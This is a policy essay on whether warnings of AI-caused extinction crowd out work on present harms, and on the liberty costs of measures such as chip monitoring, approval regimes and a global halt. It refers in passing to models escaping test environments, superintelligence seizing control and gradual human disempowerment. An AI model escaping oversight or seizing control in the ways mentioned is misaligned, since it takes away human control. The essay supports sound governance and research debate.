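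Online behavior in 2023 gives a little more evidence. Google searches for algorithmic bias increased after extinction risk from AI became news that spring. After adjusting for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk were positively associated with searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and negatively associated with searches about copyright. Both associations were weak, and other events could explain them. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, who all criticize the AI industry for present harms, each gained an unusual number of Twitter followers at around the same time. Talk of extinction may therefore have brought them an audience, even if it also drew attention away from their concerns.

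### News coverage

Coverage of extinction may not reduce coverage of AI's other harms. Alexander describes a common view that every inch of newspaper space given to extinction leaves an inch less for plagiarism or data centers' water use. That would be true if editors reserved a fixed amount of space for AI, but an article about extinction may replace one about football, and a frightening story may lead an editor to put another reporter on AI.

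In the autumn of 2026, several writers responded to the alarm about extinction by discussing other harms. Grossman begins with apocalyptic fears going mainstream and goes on to the American military's use of AI to choose targets in Iran, which he blames for the bombing of an elementary school and the deaths of more than 100 children. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats the extinction warnings as one more reason to take power away from AI companies, whether or not the warnings are correct. These are opinion pieces by critics of the industry, so they do not show what happened to ordinary reporting on topics such as facial recognition.

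Search data from Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction coverage does not keep other stories out, though the data show only what readers looked up. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first AI safety summit. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Two years of warnings about extinction had not stopped the public from reacting to a present-day harm, but they had not led many people to look up regulation either, so extinction coverage may matter less than either camp supposes.

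A count of articles by subject over several years would be better evidence than any of this. Each harm's share of AI coverage would not be enough, because the share can fall while the number of articles stays the same. If a newspaper's only AI coverage is ten stories a month about deepfakes and it adds thirty about extinction, the share about deepfakes falls from 100% to 25%.

### Money and staff

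Charities that work on present-day harms kept their funding when extinction became news. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present-day harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the extinction statement. But a larger commitment followed in October 2025, when ten foundations, again including Ford, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program.

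The totals show that funding for work on other harms has not collapsed, but it could still be lower than it would otherwise have been. The foundations might have given $700 million if nobody had mentioned extinction, or only $300 million, since general alarm about AI may have prompted them to give more. The effect also depends on what donors to extinction work would otherwise have supported. Many of them come from effective altruism and might well have given to malaria nets or animal welfare instead, in which case their money was not diverted from groups that fight biased software.

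Crowding out is more plausible inside a single organization. A government institute with fifty researchers has to choose what to test, and Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025. A university department that hires a specialist in AI alignment may have no post left for a specialist in discrimination. Such choices are hard to see from outside because departments don't report which specialists they decided not to hire.

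### Legislative time

The evidence from governments in 2023 was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. At Britain's AI safety summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present-day harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since a climate summit also spends little time on habitat loss. But conservationists sometimes complain that climate change takes all the attention, so the comparison doesn't clearly support either side.

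American states provide better data because they pass so many laws. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 AI bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 99 laws the year before. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 67 deepfake restrictions among those new laws. Only California and New York passed frontier safety laws that year, so deepfake laws outnumbered frontier safety laws by more than thirty to one.

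The pattern continued in 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by July 1. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as if to a friend, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Illinois was the only state about to join California and New York in having a frontier law, and it had done so by October, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California later passed several more laws on chatbots and digital copies of people, as Jones (2026) notes for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

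The number of laws passed does not suggest that legislators are distracted from present-day harms, but it is a poor measure of how they spend their time. One fight over a frontier bill may take more hearings, staff work and lobbying than twenty uncontroversial bills on faked sexual images. Babwah Brennen says frontier models are at the forefront of state and federal debate, even though few states have passed laws about them. The 2026 count also cannot show the effect of the alarm in September, because most states had finished legislating by July.

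The history of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination fits the distraction argument better. In 2024 Colorado passed such a law, covering decisions in many parts of life. Supporters hoped other states would copy it, but none did in 2025. Virginia's legislature came closest, but the governor vetoed its bill, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Colorado put off its own law until June 2026, then cut it back heavily. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

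Colorado's law collapsed at the wrong time for attention to extinction to be the main cause. The state passed it a year after the extinction statement, while existential risk was still prominent in international politics. It collapsed in 2025 and 2026, after policymakers at the Paris summit had turned to other subjects.

Federal pressure is a more likely explanation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome, and told officials to look into withholding broadband money from states that passed them. The order made exceptions for child safety and data centers, and states passed many laws on both. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have influenced what states chose to regulate, though he notes both subjects would have been popular anyway.

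Enthusiasm for AI may also lead officials to neglect its harms, even if they pay no attention to extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026) analyzed what American states' AI committees discussed and found that 83% covered the benefits of AI for government services, while only 47% covered the risks. None mentioned any risks of AI in agriculture.

The collapse may also be less complete than it looks. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that states have moved from general laws to separate bills on health care, employment and pricing. A patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse treatment may get more protection from a narrow law on insurers than from a general ban on discrimination, but someone whose problem isn't covered by any of the narrow laws gets no protection.

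### The charge of corporate strategy

Some critics think AI companies distract people on purpose. The simplest version of this criticism is that extinction warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings double as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power, and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) presents them as a demand for unprecedented investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed.

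Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, gives a more detailed account for AlgorithmWatch. In December 1953, executives of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was dangerous. They decided to ask for more research rather than deny the evidence outright, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a new method, directing attention to a possible harm so enormous that present ones look small, and that this also lets them claim that only the people who built these systems can control them.

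Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. In the spring of 2023, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which could make discrimination and deepfakes expensive for companies. In March, Elon Musk and other executives signed the pause letter, but none of them paused. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen was pushing to weaken the AI Act within months.

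None of this proves that the speech caused the retreat. When France, Germany and Italy tried that November to replace binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, they argued that strict rules would hold back European companies, not that extinction mattered more. The act the EU adopted in 2024 still contained binding rules on AI in hiring and policing. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

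That milder version is harder to refute, and it is close to Lennard's point that such talk is convenient whatever the executives believe. Grossman thinks existential risk deserves some attention but that fixating on it helps anyone who opposes ordinary regulation. Suppose an executive believes both that AI could kill everyone and that it misleads patients. A reporter who asks about extinction will get a long interview, while one who asks about misled patients may get a statement from the legal department. The public can then hear much more about the harm that costs the company less today, even if the executive never lies.

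Alexander answered the accusation in October 2026. Besides the survey of mostly academic researchers, he cites people who left the companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander also shows that some executives had these fears before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that companies would have to cooperate to avoid an arms race.

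This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Anthropic's products, but we can't infer from it which of his sincere beliefs a company will choose to publicize.

Alexander also argues that such a plot would be stupid, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a company that frightens legislators is likely to get more regulation, and three states have now passed frontier AI laws. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September alarm, which advertising doesn't usually cause. But OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law after opposing similar bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and some critics suspect that large companies like rules that small ones cannot afford.

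Some technology executives have also used the distraction argument, so if talk of extinction is the industry's strategy, parts of the industry have worked against it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned in 2023 that speculation about the future could crowd out nearer problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, made the same case with Richards and colleagues.

### Motives, truth and effects

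A speaker's motives are poor evidence about whether a warning is true, and neither the motives nor the truth of the warning shows how it affects work on other harms. An AI executive's warning about extinction could be sincere and true and still take time away from work on surveillance. Even a cynical exaggeration could happen to help work on other harms if it got a legislature interested in AI for the first time.

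In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticizes the *Nature* editorial for dismissing the danger too easily. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests that humanity should accept at most that level of risk from a technology that could end the species. He argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have known that the risk from AI was so low.

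Price's principle shows only that someone should take the danger seriously. Talking about it could still harm other work, so the editors could be wrong about the risk but right about the distraction. Likewise, if Hoes and Gilardi are right that extinction headlines don't distract readers, that is no evidence that AI will kill anyone.

### What would show crowding out

Survey experiments test what readers think after seeing five headlines, and no one can infer from the results how a legislative committee will spend its time. The evidence on news coverage, money and legislative time so far consists of counts and examples. It lacks a comparison with what would have happened if people had talked less about extinction.

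Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026 allows one such comparison of news coverage. Coxon resigned for reasons of conscience, and the date was unrelated to how many people the police had wrongly arrested that week. Researchers could count stories about wrongful arrests, biased software and deepfakes in the weeks before and after. They would have to allow for other news, perhaps by comparing countries where the resignation got a lot of coverage with countries where it got little. A clear drop in those stories where coverage of extinction was heaviest would support the distraction argument.

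Foundations rarely publish the most useful records for tracing funding, such as the grant applications they rejected. These could show whether a foundation that began to fund work on extinction risk paid for it by cutting civil rights grants, by cutting something unrelated, or with new money.

State legislatures will provide a better test in 2027, in their first full sessions since the September alarm. Some committees will have to deal with a frontier AI bill and others won't. Researchers could compare how many hearings and staff each committee gives to bills on discrimination and surveillance, and how often those bills die without a vote. They could also ask sponsors whether they dropped one bill to make time for another. If bills on hiring software did worse only in committees that were busy with frontier AI, that would be good evidence of crowding out. If they did equally badly everywhere,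 the cause would more likely be something that affects all the states, such as pressure from Washington.

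## What measures against extinction can cost liberty, fairness and democracy

Some measures meant to prevent extinction restrict people's freedom or give somebody new power over them, so they can do harm even if they take no money from other work. The harm varies enormously, even among measures that people call AI safety regulation. Making a company report what it is training is a mild intrusion, while monitoring everyone who owns a powerful chip is a severe one.

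In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan try to define an "extraordinary" intervention by three features. The government acts on an expected harm before anyone has demonstrated it, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example with an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think its justification must be. Every measure against extinction has the first feature, since nobody can wait for a demonstration, but policymakers have some choice about the other two.

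### Reporting and approval

A reporting duty requires a company to tell a regulator that it is about to train a very large model, what dangers it expects and, later, what went wrong. Reporting doesn't directly prevent harm, but a regulator who learns that a model broke out of its test environment can warn other companies or press for the training to stop. Amodei's outline for legislation in November 2026 starts with reporting. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants a risk assessment every time a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally. Companies would also have to disclose "serious incidents", with the most sensitive details going only to regulators or independent evaluators.

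This requires a handful of companies to give up some secrecy. An official could pass trade secrets to a favored competitor, and a report about someone who tried to make a weapon may include that person's conversations with the model. A legislature can deal with most of these risks by limiting what the reports contain and punishing leaks.

Requiring approval before release goes further, because the government can refuse to give it. If the tests are good, this prevents the public release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Amodei would have government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model, and would let the government block training and internal use as well as sales. Blocking training and internal use makes sense if the danger is loss of control, since a model can escape before anyone sells it.

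But officials who can block a model can also play favorites. They could delay a chatbot whose answers embarrass the president and quickly approve one from a donor's company, and if the test results were secret, outsiders would struggle to tell. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. But his list of risks to test for includes biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks", and that last category could cover almost anything. Kapoor and Narayanan already see the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control.

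### Chips, weights and research

A company or state that wants to hide an AI project will not report it or ask for approval, but governments could look for its chips. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training an advanced model takes many specialized chips, which are easy to detect and count in large numbers and come from a concentrated supply chain. A monitoring scheme might start with a registry of chip owners and later add hardware that records each chip's location and the kind of work it does.

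The chips that could be used for secret training runs have many other uses, so a log meant to expose such runs could also show which newspaper is searching a leaked archive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an agency monitoring chips could learn a great deal about companies and the population at large, and might gain control over which AI activities go ahead. Even an honest agency's records would attract hackers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls chip governance promising but warns that governments could use it to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

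*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these tensions as structural and says better engineering alone cannot resolve them. This seems right about power but too pessimistic about privacy. Engineers could in principle design a chip that reveals only whether it took part in a training run above a certain size. But no design can determine who sets that threshold or stop a later government from lowering it. The scheme would also be unfair to countries with few or no advanced chips, which would have little influence over how others used it.

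A ban on publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would keep dangerous models from some of the people who would misuse them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall them. But a ban would also affect students who learn by taking models apart, small firms that cannot afford to train their own, and anyone who prefers not to send private questions to a large company. Governments would find it much easier to control what people ask AI, because they could put pressure on a few companies instead of millions of people with their own copies.

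Governments might also limit research. Barnett and Scher want AI developers to keep the methods behind their models secret, because more efficient methods let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips. A government that encourages this secrecy could go on to forbid publication, and it could use that power to hide embarrassing findings about its own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong intervention whether they would also stop researchers from moving between countries and, if not, where they would draw the line.

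Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The case shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology, but Kapoor and Narayanan chose a case in which the restrictions turned out to be a mistake. By contrast, nearly every country has agreed not to develop biological weapons, and few biologists complain that this has held back their science.

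### A slower pace

A slowdown would give researchers time to find the faults in one generation of models before companies use it to build the next. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would harm anyone who would have benefited from faster progress, including patients waiting for new drugs.

An agreed slowdown may also conflict with competition law. The authorities normally treat rival firms that agree to hold back their products as a cartel, and Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The authorities have good reason to be suspicious, because companies that meet to agree on a safe pace could also agree on prices, or choose a pace that prevents smaller rivals from catching up.

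Amodei's November proposals are a middle course between today's voluntary promises and a halt, and they would restrict only a few companies. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, and he wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has moved the training of its next model from November to January.

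Waiting periods may also achieve very little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to about 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, concluded that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

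Nobody has observed the process that Gould and Bostock modeled, so their exact figures deserve little trust. Their explanation is more convincing. It implies that when a rule restricts freedom only slightly because it changes little, people who fear extinction will soon ask for a harsher one.

### Rules that help the companies they bind

On the day the extinction statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of past technologies came from people who used them to gather power and wealth. They said the industry leaders who signed the statement were best placed to do this with AI, and that the rules these leaders proposed against rogue AI "would further cement their power".

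The article does not explain how this would happen, but the cost of approval could be one cause. If getting a model approved cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay a thousandth of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million would pay half. Large companies also employ most of the experts, so the official tests may end up resembling what those companies already do. Karpf makes this charge against Amodei, but a company that adopted a good practice first and then asked for a law requiring it would look the same.

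How far a rule entrenches large companies depends on which developers it covers. Requiring every developer to get approval puts start-ups at a disadvantage. If only companies that spend $500 million on a single model need approval, start-ups have no compliance costs until they spend that much, and the burden falls on their larger competitors.

The industry's lobbying is also some evidence against the argument made by Lazar and his coauthors. A winter 2025 essay in New Humanist describes how OpenAI and industry groups helped defeat a California bill on catastrophic risk in 2024. It also cites an investigation which found that pressure from companies had weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that expected such rules to protect them would have had less reason to fight them. But a company that opposes a strong rule can still profit from a weaker version it helps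 to write.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan later developed an alternative with Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands through licenses, export controls and bans on open weights. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it.

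Their case against nonproliferation is mainly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly draconian measures to keep AI in a few hands. More and more people would also depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model would then affect everyone who relied on it, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread through computers worldwide in the 2000s. If a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defenses. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions can delay its spread by only a few months.

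Resilience against an engineered disease would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Trusted experts would also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defenses. Resilience against cyberattacks would include helping hospitals, schools and power companies find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed humans for years. Anyone could download these programs, including criminals, yet they came to be used mainly for defense.

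Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from principle that when reasonable people disagree about a belief, a liberal government may not use it to justify restricting anyone's freedom. Requiring a license to develop AI depends on such a belief. Paying for better defenses may depend on one too, but it leaves people free to do as they did before.

This case is strong when the danger is misuse, and most of the measures would also help against ordinary epidemics and ordinary criminals. They do impose some restrictions, since a supplier may refuse a biologist's harmless order. Barnett and Scher doubt that defense can keep up, because biological weapons in particular seem much easier to use than to stop. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at patient work across many agencies, and think this is one reason a single sweeping ban looks so attractive.

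Resilience is a much less convincing defense against loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They favor releasing models openly because it promotes competition, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. Their preference for resilience therefore depends on a forecast that many safety researchers reject. If those researchers are right, the defenses have to work the first time, because no one can recover from extinction.

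Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the two sides to settle their disagreement. They also doubt that compromise will work, because central control might contain a superintelligence while making ordinary abuses of power worse. But they name several policies that make sense on either view, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, and duties to report incidents.

### Surveillance and a global halt

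The argument for much harsher measures comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. The urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it unless that civilization is unusually well governed. Nuclear weapons turned out to require materials that are very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Among billions of people, a few want to kill as many others as they can, and the threat of punishment does not stop someone who is willing to die.

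A society that drew such a ball would have to prevent almost every attempt, so it would need to know what almost everyone was doing. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to develop the ability to build such a system, though he doesn't recommend building it now. He says this reason has to be weighed against the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control ready for any tyrant to use.

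Bostrom's reasoning holds if individuals could use the technology and no ordinary defense would work. We don't know whether AI will ever meet those conditions. The surveillance would also have to stay under the control of people who wouldn't abuse it for as long as the technology existed, which might be forever. Bostrom is weighing the probability of devastation without surveillance against the probability of tyranny with it, and we have no good estimate of either.

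Barnett and Scher would surveil AI projects, not people's whole lives. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments would then use it to halt frontier AI development, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build such systems safely.

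A halt to advanced AI development would need international enforcement, which could lower the risk more than any national rule because it would reach developers everywhere. International enforcement would also be the hardest measure to make democratic. Inspectors might enter data centers in countries whose citizens had no say in the rules, and a great power might call a rival's ordinary research dangerous to keep the rival weak. At the extreme, New Humanist reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested that the United States consider airstrikes on rogue data centers if international regulation fails.

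Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends. They propose to reduce this risk through a treaty that puts the same duties on every country and has many countries enforce it together. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under a halt, medium if governments go on regulating lightly, and high if the United States tries to win the race alone. If these ratings are right, a halt would greatly reduce the risk of losing control without making tyranny more likely. But the ratings are only their own judgments, and they list how to stop someone from seizing the Off Switch as an open research question.

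A long halt could also become more intrusive with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. Barnett and Scher expect that governments may have to monitor more chips over time for this reason. Governments could slow the trend by restricting research, but that would limit another freedom. A halt that begins with monitoring a few data centers might therefore end up requiring surveillance close to what Bostrom describes, unless researchers solve the safety problem first.

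### Safeguards

The simplest way for legislators to limit abuse is to write narrow rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends keeping consumer hardware out of the controls as far as possible, using technology that protects privacy, and reviewing the controls regularly. A law can also let a company appeal to a judge when the regulator blocks its model, require the regulator to publish its reasons, and expire unless the legislature renews it. The New Humanist essay credits the EU's AI Act with approval by elected representatives, clear rules and a right to complain, but finds no firm expiry date in it. It also notes that neither Parliament nor Congress legislated to create the British and American AI safety institutes.

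Expiry dates on emergency powers help less than one might hope. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and several of its surveillance powers were due to expire in 2005. Congress kept renewing them until they lapsed in 2020. But the 2015 deadline gave opponents the leverage to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

The same history is also an argument for acting early. Frightened legislators write broad laws quickly, so a narrow law passed in calm conditions could prevent a harsher one, either by averting the disaster or by giving officials something to use when it comes. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into more onerous measures later. But a narrow law could also leave behind the tools for enforcing a broad one, and the danger depends on what those tools are. Reports from five companies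 would be of little use against the public, but a government that wanted to silence someone would find a remote shutdown device in every chip very useful.

Amodei proposes two further checks, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, and obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. States and juries could then still act if the federal regulator became too friendly with the industry. These checks would do much less to restrain a regulator that went too far.

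Leaving AI companies alone also harms liberty. A few firms would decide who gets the most capable systems and on what terms, and a small group might use such systems to seize a state. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most restrictions, count concentration of power among the serious risks of ordinary AI. A fair assessment of any safety rule therefore compares it with what companies would do without the rule.

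### Two laws under the proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a law may restrict a right. In its usual form it has four steps:

1. The law must have a legitimate aim.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim.
3. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well.
4. It must be balanced, so that the benefit justifies the burden.

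A law meant to prevent extinction could require any company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell a regulator. Another could require everyone who owns an advanced AI chip to let the government monitor it.

Monitoring and a reporting duty both have a legitimate aim, since protecting life is one of the main purposes of a state. Doubts about how likely extinction is belong in the later steps of the test. Both measures are also suitable, because courts usually require only that a law contribute to its aim. Monitoring would contribute more, because it could catch a company that trained a model in secret, while a reporting duty works only if companies obey it.

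The obvious alternative to a reporting duty is a voluntary promise, but that would not work as well because, as Amodei points out, a single company's defection could put the public at risk. The reporting duty is therefore necessary. A less restrictive alternative to monitoring would be to make chip sellers and data centers report any customer with more than a thousand chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy about 32,000 of them for three months. A university laboratory with eight chips would need about a thousand years. Reports on large customers would reveal nearly every project that matters, though a group of small owners could still pool their chips in secret. A strict court might accept that this gap makes monitoring necessary.

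Monitoring is not justified, because it would give the state a lasting means of watching hospitals, universities and newspapers but would catch only an unlikely conspiracy of small owners. The reporting duty requires some paperwork from a few rich companies, and even a modest improvement in the chance of noticing a dangerous project is worth that burden.

The result depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. If that fell by a factor of three each year, then by 2031 the university's eight chips could do the equivalent work in about four years, and by 2036 in under a week. Reports from large companies would then leave out much of the danger, and a court might have to seriously consider monitoring, with warrants and strict limits on what the government could keep. A legislature that passes the reporting duty today could prepare for this by stating what evidence would justify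 a lower threshold and requiring a new vote before lowering it.

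## How harms to liberty and democracy could become existential

A government that can monitor everyone and silence its critics has already harmed its people's liberty. If nobody can ever take that power away, the harm is also existential. Some researchers therefore think it is a mistake to weigh existential risk against harms to liberty and democracy. They see surveillance, faked media and concentrated power as early stages of a process that could end in existential catastrophe, so they think work on these problems also addresses existential risk.

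That argument holds only if each stage leads to the next. There is good evidence that AI already causes the early harms, but very little evidence that the result could be permanent.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that gradually weaken society, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

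The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws the steps of this mechanism from systems analysis. A failure in one place spreads to whatever depends on it. The damage grows as it spreads, because each failure puts more strain on the parts that still work. Past some threshold the whole system changes, and fixing the original fault no longer restores it. The North American blackout of August 2003 went through every step but the last. Power lines in Ohio touched trees, a software fault disabled the alarms in a control room, and within hours about 50 million people had no electricity. Most of them had it back within about two days.

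Kasirzadeh's main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume the state is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them so distrustful and divided that governments struggle to restore order. Each government is too busy at home to coordinate with the others, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization collapses.

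The present-day harms at the start of this scenario are real. Kasirzadeh cites phone hacking aimed at opposition politicians in Greece, spyware that Poland used against civil society, and research in which people changed what they said when they thought the state might be watching. The later steps are speculative, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate their likelihood, leaving future simulations to test them. Much of the damage comes from the attack on the power grids, which would be a disaster even in a fair and trusting society. The example therefore explains how earlier harms could turn a disaster into a collapse better than how they could cause a disaster.

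### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voters and consumers also influence institutions deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

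They expect AI to weaken this dependence in stages. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business to competitors. Workers lose their wages and, with them, their influence as customers. Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, and use AI for policing, administration and defense. A government in that position loses little by ignoring its citizens, who can no longer put pressure on it by striking or refusing orders. Meanwhile, AI companies spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which helps them make even more money.

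People might still vote, and might even be richer than today, but have hardly any influence over what happens. In the worst case, businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy, and they can no longer afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and leaves people unable to pay for basic needs. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

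As a remedy, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

The present-day harms that could start this process are job losses and corporate lobbying. Lobbying is well documented, and Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry's decades of influence over laws and attitudes. The evidence on jobs is less favorable to their argument, since they acknowledge that labor's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century despite extensive automation. But they argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI could take over nearly all of them.

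People who argue that democracy depends on how a state gets its revenue cite "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens more easily. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth went with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), found no general tendency for oil to make a country more authoritarian. Pensioners also complicate the argument. Most of them do no paid work and could not fight in a war, yet politicians court them because they vote. Legal rights can evidently protect people the economy does not need, at least while the police and soldiers who would have to suppress them include their own children.

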